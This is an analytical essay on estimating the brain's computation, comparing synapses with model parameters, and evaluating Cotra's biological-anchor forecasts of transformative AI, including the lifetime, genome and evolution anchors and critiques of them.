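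The networks' builders wanted to reproduce the exact firing of each cell, whereas Moravec wanted to extract the same useful information from an image as the retina does, so these results shouldn't be read as corrections of his number. The computation per cell also depends on how many cells share a network. For the salamander model, it is about 2×10^9 FLOP/s if the network models only the handful of cells in a typical experiment, and 10^7 FLOP/s if it models 2,500. Carlsmith treats the results as weak evidence that his own range is too low.

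Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching their pace takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires knowing what share of the brain's processing goes into the same task and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to do it as well as a person. Carlsmith tries several guesses for both and gets 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. He doubts that the share is a meaningful quantity, and compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He also admits that he more or less invented the largest adjustment, a factor of 1,000.

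### How much detail to copy

The widest range of estimates comes from asking how closely a machine must copy the brain. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures from their study:

| What the emulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
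| The chemicals taking part in each cell's metabolism | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 28 orders of magnitude, or about 140 years of progress if computing power doubles every 18 months. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between individual spikes and metabolism, a range that still spans seven orders of magnitude. Emulation is also a more demanding goal than Carlsmith's, since a machine could perform every task a brain can without resembling one inside.

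The best evidence for a high figure comes from work on single neurons. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers, which by Carlsmith's calculation uses about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For the brain's 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2×10^21 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the complexity seems to come from that receptor.

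This result shows that neurons can be hard to predict, but it doesn't show that they do a lot of useful computing. A hurricane may take a supercomputer to predict, but it can't do a supercomputer's work. The researchers thought a much smaller network might be enough. They also proposed a good test, which is to try to teach a real neuron a task that their seven-layer network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned it, the case for a high figure would be much stronger.

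Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect fewer operations. A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, which join up like the branches of a tree, so signals can combine in complicated ways at no more places than there are inputs. Suppose a simple neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then performs a complicated step that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each perform a complicated step of their own first, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with one such step for every input, the total grows about elevenfold.

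But this comparison counts operations for every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's main estimate counts them only when a signal arrives, so its baseline is far lower. If the branches have to be recalculated every millisecond even when no signal arrives, adding 100 or 1,000 of them could multiply the computation required by a similar amount. He considers computation in dendrites the largest uncertainty in his estimate for firing decisions.

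### Enough and required

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had already used computation in dendrites to argue that human-level AI was far off. In 2015 he put the brain at about 10^21 FLOP/s, a figure Carlsmith includes in his survey of earlier estimates. Dettmers estimated that the fastest computer of 2013 reached 0.58×10^15 FLOP/s in practical use, nearly two million times less. He concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI far surpasses people, was unlikely this century.

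The figure of 10^21 FLOP/s could still be right as a description of what goes on in neurons, and it is close to the one implied by Beniaguev's network. But the inference that AI is therefore far off has fared badly. A language model such as LLaMa-3.1-405B performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 8×10^11 FLOP. Producing ten tokens per second, which is faster than people type, therefore takes about 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundred-millionth of Dettmers's figure. Yet in the imitation game, interrogators took that model for the human about as often as they chose the real person. Conversation is only part of what a brain does, but few people would have expected it to take so little computation if thinking like a human required 10^21 FLOP/s.

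Dettmers's total also depends heavily on the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains about 80% of its neurons. A very small number of people are born without one. Some have severe impairments, but others reportedly have nearly normal intelligence. A forecaster interested in reasoning or language therefore probably should not count all of the cerebellum's activity.

Dettmers's argument works only if matching the brain requires 10^21 FLOP/s, which is much harder to show than that 10^21 is enough. Carlsmith claims only that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that 10^21 is enough with over 90% confidence. His confidence in the higher figure is based partly on physical limits to how much computing the brain's energy supply allows, and partly on the lower estimates from most other methods.

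He finds the reasons to go below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 more persuasive than the reasons to go above it. For example, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can often be described with only about ten variables, which suggests that modelling every neuron may be wasteful. But he acknowledges that the people he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates, and that experts start from opposite assumptions. Some accept a simple model until there is evidence that it needs more detail, while others assume that all the biological detail matters until someone shows that it doesn't. Because there is so little evidence about what most of the brain is computing, estimates depend heavily on which assumption an expert starts from.

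### Memory, bandwidth and speed in sequence

All these estimates assume that FLOP/s would be a machine's limiting resource. Carlsmith says explicitly that his figures apply to a computer with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy.

The assumption matters a lot for memory. A V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s, which is within his range for the whole brain, but it has only about 3×10^10 bytes of onboard memory. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips. Together they would perform at least 3×10^17 FLOP/s, hundreds of times the 10^15 he thinks is probably enough, so the builder of a machine that needs a byte per synapse would be paying mostly for memory.

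Moravec (1998) observed in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, because customers balanced their spending between memory and speed. The brain seemed to fit the pattern, with 10^14 synapses holding about a byte each and a speed of 10^14 instructions per second. If so, a forecaster could use either memory or speed and get the same answer. But the V100 has only about 0.0003 bytes for each FLOP per second, so the two answers can now differ by a factor of thousands.

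A single V100 chip has more bandwidth, the rate at which a system moves data, than the brain does by a rough estimate from Paul Christiano, another adviser on the project, though the chip has thousands of times less memory. Christiano estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3×10^11 to other chips. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain's communication with that of supercomputers and used the usual ratio of communication to computing to estimate that the brain performs 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate closely and gives them little weight.

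FLOP/s also leave out the order in which operations can happen. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does at the speed of perception must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. The asymmetry described earlier favours the machine here, because fast sequential steps can replace slow parallel ones, but generally not the reverse.

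His example is a spreadsheet program on a computer that runs at 100 steps per second. The computer might need a billion processors to look up stored answers that a faster machine could calculate, and counting their operations would greatly exaggerate how much work a spreadsheet involves. Similarly, he argues that noisy synapses would need far more parts than a transistor circuit to add two 16-bit numbers exactly. He concludes that a sufficiently skilled builder could match human intelligence with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

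That seems right about what is possible, but it doesn't establish how many fewer, or when anyone will have the skill. Current AI hardware also exploits only part of the advantage. At about 10^9 ticks per second, a V100 reaches 10^14 FLOP/s by performing about 100,000 operations at once, so it too depends on work that can be split into many parts and done simultaneously.

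## Neurons, synapses and parameters

Connections are easier to count than operations. Counting them doesn't require guessing how often neurons fire or how much arithmetic it takes to imitate a signal, and many developers publish the size of their models. The usual comparison is between the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and the parameters of a neural network.

### What a synapse and a parameter have in common

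An artificial neural network is made of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are signals from other units. The weights, w, and the offset, b, are parameters. A synapse is similar to a weight because its strength scales the effect of an incoming signal and changes with learning. If every connection in a network has its own weight, the network has about as many parameters as connections.

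The analogy between synapses and parameters fails in several ways. They hold different amounts of information, by a factor that depends heavily on how one measures it. They also work at very different rates. A synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, or at most about 10^9 in thirty years. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses each parameter at least 1.5×10^13 times, if the model uses every parameter for every token.

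Some networks also use one parameter in many places. An image classifier typically applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, whereas a biological visual system needs separate synapses for each position.

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters when training ends. During a conversation, the model holds new information in a temporary record of the text so far. Synapses continue to strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear while the brain is in use, so they can store new information that a frozen model's parameters can't.

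Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Its successor is the same size, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

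| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Synapses per parameter | Synapses per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 250 | 250 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 100 | 2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 36 | 960 |

The last two columns assume 10^14 synapses; with 10^15, their values would be ten times larger. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that his company was training larger models, with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). The same article implies that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have about 3 trillion, which would make them slightly larger than Kimi K3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

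The largest openly available models grew about sevenfold in two years, from LLaMa-3.1-405B in July 2024 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, or 0.42 orders of magnitude per year. At that pace they would reach 10^14 parameters in early 2030 and 10^15 in 2032. But the number of parameters active for each token fell by a factor of four between those two models, so the gap with the brain widened by that count. The models were not getting worse, since Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in overall intelligence in one independent evaluation.

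### Hinton's inference

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he says that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more than any person. He infers that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections."

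Fortune (2023) quotes his estimate that the chatbot holds "hundreds of times" as much knowledge as a person. If he is right, it holds at least ten thousand times as much per connection.

The forecaster assumes that a parameter is worth about as much as a synapse, and infers that the machine is a small fraction of the way to a brain. Hinton instead works out what a parameter is worth from what the machine can do. His approach is better because it replaces the forecaster's assumption with an observation. It shows that a machine can store a great deal of knowledge with far fewer connections than a brain has.

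His explanation, that the chatbot has a better learning method, is less well supported. A quiz doesn't measure what a person knows about keeping their balance or recognising a face, and a large share of the brain's synapses may serve such abilities. The chatbot has also read far more than any person could, and no learning method could teach someone facts they have never come across.

Another of Hinton's calculations suggests why brains might need so many connections. In an interview with AIhub, he treats each fixation of the eyes as one training example and estimates that people make about 10 billion in a lifetime. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain has 10,000 synapses for each example. The model with 8 billion parameters, by contrast, was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens for each parameter. A fixation and a token are hardly equivalent, but the two ratios differ by more than seven orders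 of magnitude. The brain may use many connections because it has to learn from little experience, while developers with plenty of text can use fewer parameters.

If that is right, the number of parameters a machine needs depends on how much data it has, and synapses can't be converted to parameters at a fixed rate. Hinton also doubts that brains are much better than trained models at learning from a few examples. He thinks people used to compare undergraduates with untrained networks, when the right comparison was with trained language models on a task new to both.

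### What neuron counts predict about animals

If counting parts is a good way to compare minds, it should at least work among animals, whose brains are made of similar cells. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method for estimating the number of neurons in a brain. Researchers dissolve brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, count a sample and scale up. This method gave about 86 billion neurons for the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex.

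Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in the cortex, or in the equivalent part of a bird's brain, predicts cognitive ability better than brain size does. The African elephant, for example, has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly 98% of them are in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex. She and her colleagues also found that some parrots and crows have as many forebrain neurons as monkeys with much larger brains, which may help explain how well these birds solve problems.

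In 2014, researchers using a different counting method from Herculano-Houzel's estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Either that count is wrong, as she suspects, or the number of cortical neurons doesn't track intelligence across species in the way she proposes. Kai Caspar and colleagues also disputed her 2023 estimate that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about as many of these neurons as a baboon. They argued that the number was too high, and that neuron counts are in any case a poor guide to animal behavior.

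Insects strengthen the critics' case. A honeybee has only about a million neurons. Yet Barron explains in *Flexible abstract rhythm perception in bumble bees* that bumblebees can recognise a rhythm at different speeds and even when it reaches them through a different sense. Scientists had thought that only people, a few other mammals and some birds could grasp rhythm. Medical Xpress (2020) describes an experiment that tested bees and people in the same way on whether they pick up statistical patterns in what they see. Both did, but they used fundamentally different computational methods, which a count of neurons would not reveal.

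Neuron counts are probably useful for comparing animals with similar brains. But even a perfect ranking of species would not give a forecaster the factor needed to convert neurons to parameters, because it would only compare animals with each other.

### Bees and image classifiers

Testing the conversion factor requires comparing an animal and a machine on the same task. Cotra had suggested that computer vision models were about as capable as bees while using a similar amount of computing. An intern at Open Philanthropy checked this by comparing published results for bees and vision models on one of the hardest visual tasks that bees have learned.

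In the 2004 bee experiment, Shaowu Zhang and colleagues showed bees a picture at the entrance to a maze. Further in, the bees had to choose among four pictures: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Sugar water lay behind the one that matched. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They did as well when the researchers used new pictures and the correct one matched the picture at the entrance only in category, although nobody had trained them to match by category.

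The machine was a 2019 image classifier that sorted small pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each. It was right 72.8% of the time. The intern estimated that 60% accuracy with four choices corresponds to about 55% with five, so the classifier did somewhat better. The computing for each choice works out as follows.

| Step | Bee | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10^9 synapses | roughly 10^7 parameters |
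| Whole brain, by Carlsmith's method | 1.3×10^10 FLOP/s | |
| Share used for the task (a third) | 4×10^9 FLOP/s | |
| Time per choice | 5 seconds | |
| **Computing per choice** | **2×10^10 FLOP** | **2×10^7 FLOP** |

The bee therefore uses about a thousand times as much computing power as the machine. If the same were true of people, a machine could match a brain with 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s instead of 10^13 to 10^17. Putting that range into Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2035. The intern recommended moving it only to 2045. He or she also concluded that the comparison broadly supported Cotra's method, since a factor of a thousand is not much larger than the uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

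That standard is lenient, because a method that can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still pass can't date anything to within a decade. The factor itself is also uncertain. The five seconds is a guess, and the bees would have seen the pictures as grids of about 20 by 20 pixels, which may explain many of their mistakes.

The larger problem is that the classifier does nothing else, while the bee also has to fly, judge distances and find its way home. After allowing for this, one reviewer guessed that a transformative model might need a twentieth of the brain's computing power instead of a thousandth. The comparison also leaves out the bees' greatest strength, learning a new kind of task from four pictures.

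### Moravec's ladder

Moravec (2000) used animals as milestones, proposing in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that robots would repeat the evolution of vertebrate intelligence in four generations. The essay dates only the first generation, to about 2010. The later dates below come from his 1998 book *Robot*, which places the generations ten years apart.

| Brain | MIPS | Date | What the robot can do |
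|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | Carry out almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2020 | Improve at its work through reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2030 | Rehearse actions in a simulation of the world |
| Human | 100 million | 2040 | Abstract, generalise and reason |

The animals in the table correspond only loosely to its figures. Moravec estimates that a gram of rat brain is equivalent to about 50,000 MIPS. At that rate, a mouse's brain of about 0.4 grams would be equivalent to only about 20,000 MIPS, a fifth of the figure in the table.

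He found the same progression in the past. Robots of about 1950 that steered towards a light behaved like bacteria, and a robot cart that took five hours to cross 30 metres in 1980 was comparable to a slug. He also plotted the memory of large computers against the nervous systems of the largest-brained animals of each era, matching one bit to one neuron. Computer memory grew as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years, so he concluded that technology was "re-evolving mind" ten million times faster. He admitted that matching bits to neurons was arbitrary but said, correctly, that a different match would leave the rate unchanged. It would, however, change the forecast date at which the two lines meet.

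Machines did not gain abilities in the order of the ladder. By 2025, language models could pass for people in conversation, and AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. No robot could yet run through a cluttered attic, squeeze under a door and escape from a cat, as a mouse can. Computing power doesn't explain this order, because if one FLOP counts as one instruction, a single V100 chip, on sale since 2017, matches Moravec's figure for a human and exceeds his figure for a mouse a thousandfold.

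It may seem surprising that Moravec made this mistake, because in 1988 he observed that it is easier to give computers an adult's performance on an intelligence test than a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He thought this was because evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while people do arithmetic slowly and awkwardly with brains that evolved for other purposes.

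He put reasoning last because he thought a program's symbols would mean nothing until they were tied to a robot's simulation of physical things. A robot with a monkey's abilities therefore had to come before one with a human's. Language models learned to use abstractions from text, without that step. Abilities evolved in the order animals needed them, but engineers had readily available data for reasoning before they had it for the earlier abilities.

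### From a wiring map to a working brain

A map of which neuron connects to which contains far more information than a count, but it doesn't show what a nervous system does. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) switched on the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the worm's long-known wiring would suggest. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with, and a wiring map leaves those signals out.

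Maps of larger brains have still proved useful. In 2024 an international group published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A language model with 50 million parameters would be tiny, but a fruit fly with about that many synapses can walk, fly, court and find food. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation by giving every neuron the same simple rule for firing and using predictions of which connections excite and which inhibit. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

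Janne Lappalainen and colleagues instead started with a wiring map of part of the fly's visual system, left the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses adjustable, and trained the resulting network to detect motion. Its units then responded much as the real neurons do. In both cases the map ruled out many possibilities, but the researchers had to add information it didn't contain, which for Lappalainen's group included the circuit's purpose.

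The largest mammalian map of this kind, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of its brain, and contains more than 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, to relate the wiring to what the cells respond to.

Anyone with enough storage can download all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 and run it, because the files and the published design specify every connection, its exact strength and the rule for using it. A wiring map of a brain shows the connections but gives, at best, a rough idea of their strengths. Even with the complete files, people have to run and test Kimi K3 to find out what it can do.

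## Training totals: a lifetime, the genome and evolution

A machine with a brain's speed and memory still needs a program, and finding it takes computing power too. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra said that earlier brain-based forecasts had predicted human-level AI too early because they underestimated the computing power needed to search for the program.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much compute it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train a single model whose copies would transform the world economy. She makes six estimates, each from a different biological starting point, with medians from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. When she released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux", and later summaries give slightly different ones.

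### From a brain to a training run

Three of the six anchors assume an ordinary neural network, scaled up until it does about as much computing as a brain. Cotra calculates the cost of training it as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the length of one training sample in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of samples needed to train a model of that size.

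A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words, the amount a person reads in a second. If a model performs a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain but also reads a thousand times as fast as a person, it performs the same number of FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

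For F, Cotra multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain by her gap factor of ten to get 10^16 FLOP/s. In the interview she explains that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, but a model could probably be transformative while doing somewhat less than a person, which offsets about one of those orders of magnitude.

Cotra gets P from the design of existing networks. They typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input, and a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, so it would perform 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She uses about 30, which makes P roughly 3×10^14, within the usual range for the number of synapses in a human brain.

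Larger models need more data, and she estimates that the number of samples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. In a worked example she sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. For the brain-sized model, that gives

1,700 × (3×10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5×10^14 samples

or about two per parameter. If each sample lasts one subjective second, training takes 6.5×10^14 × 10^16 = 6.5×10^30 FLOP.

The brain's FLOP/s, F, is the only biological measurement in this calculation. It affects the answer in two ways, because a larger F also means a larger P and therefore more samples. A tenfold error in F changes the answer by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. The rest of the calculation extrapolates from machine learning to a model over 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, which had 175 billion parameters. Developers also don't have to follow the formula. The Llama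 model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about a hundred times as many tokens as the formula gives for its size, because extra training can make a small model good enough to replace one that costs more to run.

### Horizon length

H is the effective horizon length, which Cotra defines as the average amount of data a model must process to tell whether a small change to it has made it better or worse (quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*). A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback after every word, so the horizon can be a second or less. When a model is learning to run a research project, months may pass before anyone knows whether a change in its approach helped.

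Because H multiplies everything else, it has an enormous effect. Cotra divides the plausible range into three, giving each a separate anchor.

| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Formula with middle values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2×10^32 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2×10^35 FLOP | 3×10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2×10^38 FLOP | 10^38 FLOP |

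Her medians come from a simulation that draws every input from a range, so they needn't equal the product of the middle values. But the middle horizons span six orders of magnitude and her medians span seven, which suggests she rounded generously. Epoch AI's guide gives 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, though a factor of ten matters little here.

Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with how slowly machines learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while a human professional needs a few years. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that did so, so she thought they would have to train a model to be good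 at learning. Evolution seems to have made animals better at learning over many generations, and it may take most of a lifetime to show that one brain learns better than another. If so, one training sample could last months or years.

There are also good reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can reward an action immediately, without waiting for its consequences, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. Short-term skill can also make up for weak planning. OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes in games that lasted about twenty, but it beat human players because it was so good at fast combat.

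Most training probably mixes skills of different lengths. Suppose a share q of the samples goes to one-second skills, the same share of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. Nobody knows which value of q is closer to the truth, and Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

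The success of language models favours short horizons. They acquire much of their ability by predicting one token at a time, and even GPT-3 could learn some simple tasks from a few examples in its prompt. It is still unclear whether short horizons are enough for skills that take a person months to learn.

### A lifetime of brain activity

The lifetime anchor needs no scaling formula. Cotra assumes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

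10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Stopping at age 18 would lower the total by less than half. The brain's FLOP/s is a much larger source of error.

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times this amount, so 10^24 FLOP is clearly not enough with the methods developers use. Cotra did not expect it to be enough, and raised the median about a thousandfold, to 10^27. She admits she chose this factor "somewhat arbitrarily". One reason for the increase was that existing models needed far more experience than a person gets, about 100 lifetimes of reading for GPT-3 and 10,000 lifetimes of play for AlphaStar. Another was that babies are born with a head start, perhaps including some sense of what faces look like, how objects behave and how languages are built. A model would have to learn these things or have researchers build them in.

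She then made a second adjustment, reasoning that if a transformative model could be trained with no more than AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, some company would surely have done it already. She ruled out anything below that level and reduced the probability of anything between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP, four orders of magnitude above the biological figure. Part of that difference comes only from the fact that no company had built such a model by 2020.

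The lifetime anchor also conflicts with the neural-network anchors. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 10^27 FLOP covers only 10^11 seconds of experience, while the formula requires 6.5×10^14 samples. Cotra could reconcile them by assuming a much smaller model, with 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds. She thought a model that small was quite unlikely to be enough, because it would have to be far more efficient than a brain.

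LLaMa-3.1-405B comes close to that description. At four or five tokens per subjective second, it uses about 4×10^12 FLOP per subjective second, only a few times Cotra's estimate for a mouse's brain. It isn't transformative, but it can pass for a person in conversation. This makes the small-model route look more promising than it did in 2020, at least for abilities that a model can learn from text.

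### The size of a genome

If babies start with an advantage, evolution had to find the information that gives it to them. The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, rather than among all possible ways to wire a brain. Cotra keeps F at 10^16 but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5×10^8. She assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, since selection depends on how the life of a genome's owner turns out. With middle values, the formula gives about 4×10^34 FLOP, while the median of her simulation is 3×10^33.

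The genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 6×10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. At one byte per parameter, that is equivalent to 750 million parameters. The choice of one byte is arbitrary, but other choices give similar answers. The genome would be equivalent to about 380 million parameters at 16 bits each, or about 1.7 billion at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues recovered from trained models.

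Deciding which part of the genome to count is harder. Only 1 to 2% of it, roughly 10 megabytes, codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, but much of it is repetitive or has no known function. Cotra notes that a more careful estimate would count only the fraction that affects how the brain develops. Genome size also can't explain why people are cleverer than mice, because a mouse's genome is about as large as ours.

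A genome also cannot list the brain's connections, because 6×10^9 bits spread over 10^14 synapses is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit each. The genome must contain rules for how a brain grows and learns, and only a living cell can carry out those rules. A network with 750 million parameters would need equally compact rules, and each parameter would have to take part in over ten million operations per second, compared with at most 1,000 in the networks Cotra considered.

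She was therefore sceptical that researchers could soon design such a network. She found it more plausible that the size of the genome indicates how many long samples an ordinary network needs, with short ones teaching it everything else. But she also had evidence against this. Consider a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does, and suppose it needs a tenth of the computing power of a mouse's brain. With one hour-long sample for each byte in a mouse's genome, training takes

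10^11 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5×10^8 samples = 2.7×10^23 FLOP

That would have cost less than $3 million at the prices she assumed. Her ordinary formula, with 3 billion parameters, gives about 2×10^25 FLOP, or $200 million. Nobody had built such a model despite various attempts, which is easier to explain if building one cost $200 million. The reason could also be that nobody had tried the right kind of training.

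### Evolution as a training run

The evolution anchor assumes no head start at all. It adds up the activity of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Most animals have always been tiny, so Cotra bases her estimate on nematodes, a group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. About 10^20 to 10^22 of them are alive today. *C. elegans* has around 7,500 synapses, and she allows 10^4 FLOP/s per worm:

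10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Her source dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago (1.9×10^16 seconds), though elsewhere she refers to a billion years (3.2×10^16 seconds). The difference hardly matters for a number this uncertain. By her figures, leaving out larger animals also matters little. Today's seven billion people perform about 7×10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10^25 she assigns to the worms, and for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none.

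*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) assumes 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, then multiplies by ten to include other animals. This gives 10^25 neurons, compared with about 3×10^23 for the worms in Cotra's estimate. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the 10^25 neurons for a billion years would take 3×10^44 FLOP, over a thousand times Cotra's total. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s for a computer that reruns evolution in one year, although the inputs they list put the bottom of the range nearer 10^34.

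As a prediction of what engineers will need, 10^41 FLOP already looks much too high. By Cotra's count, Grok 4's training took as much computing as 50 seconds of evolution, yet Grok 4 can write an essay, an ability that took evolution far longer to produce. She made the same argument about AlphaStar, whose training was equivalent to less than one second of evolution. She treats the 10^41 FLOP anchor as close to an upper limit, and thinks there is a 90% chance that this much computing or less would be enough.

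She could have lowered the median to account for ways engineers can improve on evolution, but she left it at 10^41 as what she calls an "easy fudge" to make up for anything she had failed to count.

### What the count leaves out

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that Cotra left out the environment the animals lived in. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so a rerun of evolution must also simulate the animal's surroundings, just as a program that learns Go must keep track of the board. He says it is unclear how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. His examples range from Minecraft, which needs a computer with about 5×10^11 FLOP/s, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere.

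Simulating one shared world might take no more computation than simulating the brains. Earth's surface is about 5×10^14 square metres, so the world could use 2×10^10 FLOP/s per square metre before it matched the brains. That would give each ten-metre square as much computing power as four computers running Minecraft. But if every worm needed a Minecraft world of its own, the worlds would take 5×10^32 FLOP/s, or 5×10^48 FLOP in total, and the brains would add almost nothing to that.

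Shulman and Bostrom doubt that an environment closely modelled on nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial one that takes little computation and is designed to test reasoning could work better. That seems likely, but it weakens the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to work out how simple a world could be and still evolve intelligence, but gave up after about 15 hours. They noted that any answer would rest on speculation about what might work rather than on what evolution required.

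*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger Meandering Moose, makes a deeper objection. The brain's activity changes the brain during a lifetime, so it is reasonable to count that activity as training. Evolution changes DNA instead, and a worm's nerve signals affect the next generation only by helping the worm survive and reproduce, as its gut does. The blogger therefore counts every atom: 10^28 in a person, times 10^10 people, times 10^6 for other life and the environment. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, this gives 10^60 FLOP (the post says 10^70, apparently by mistake).

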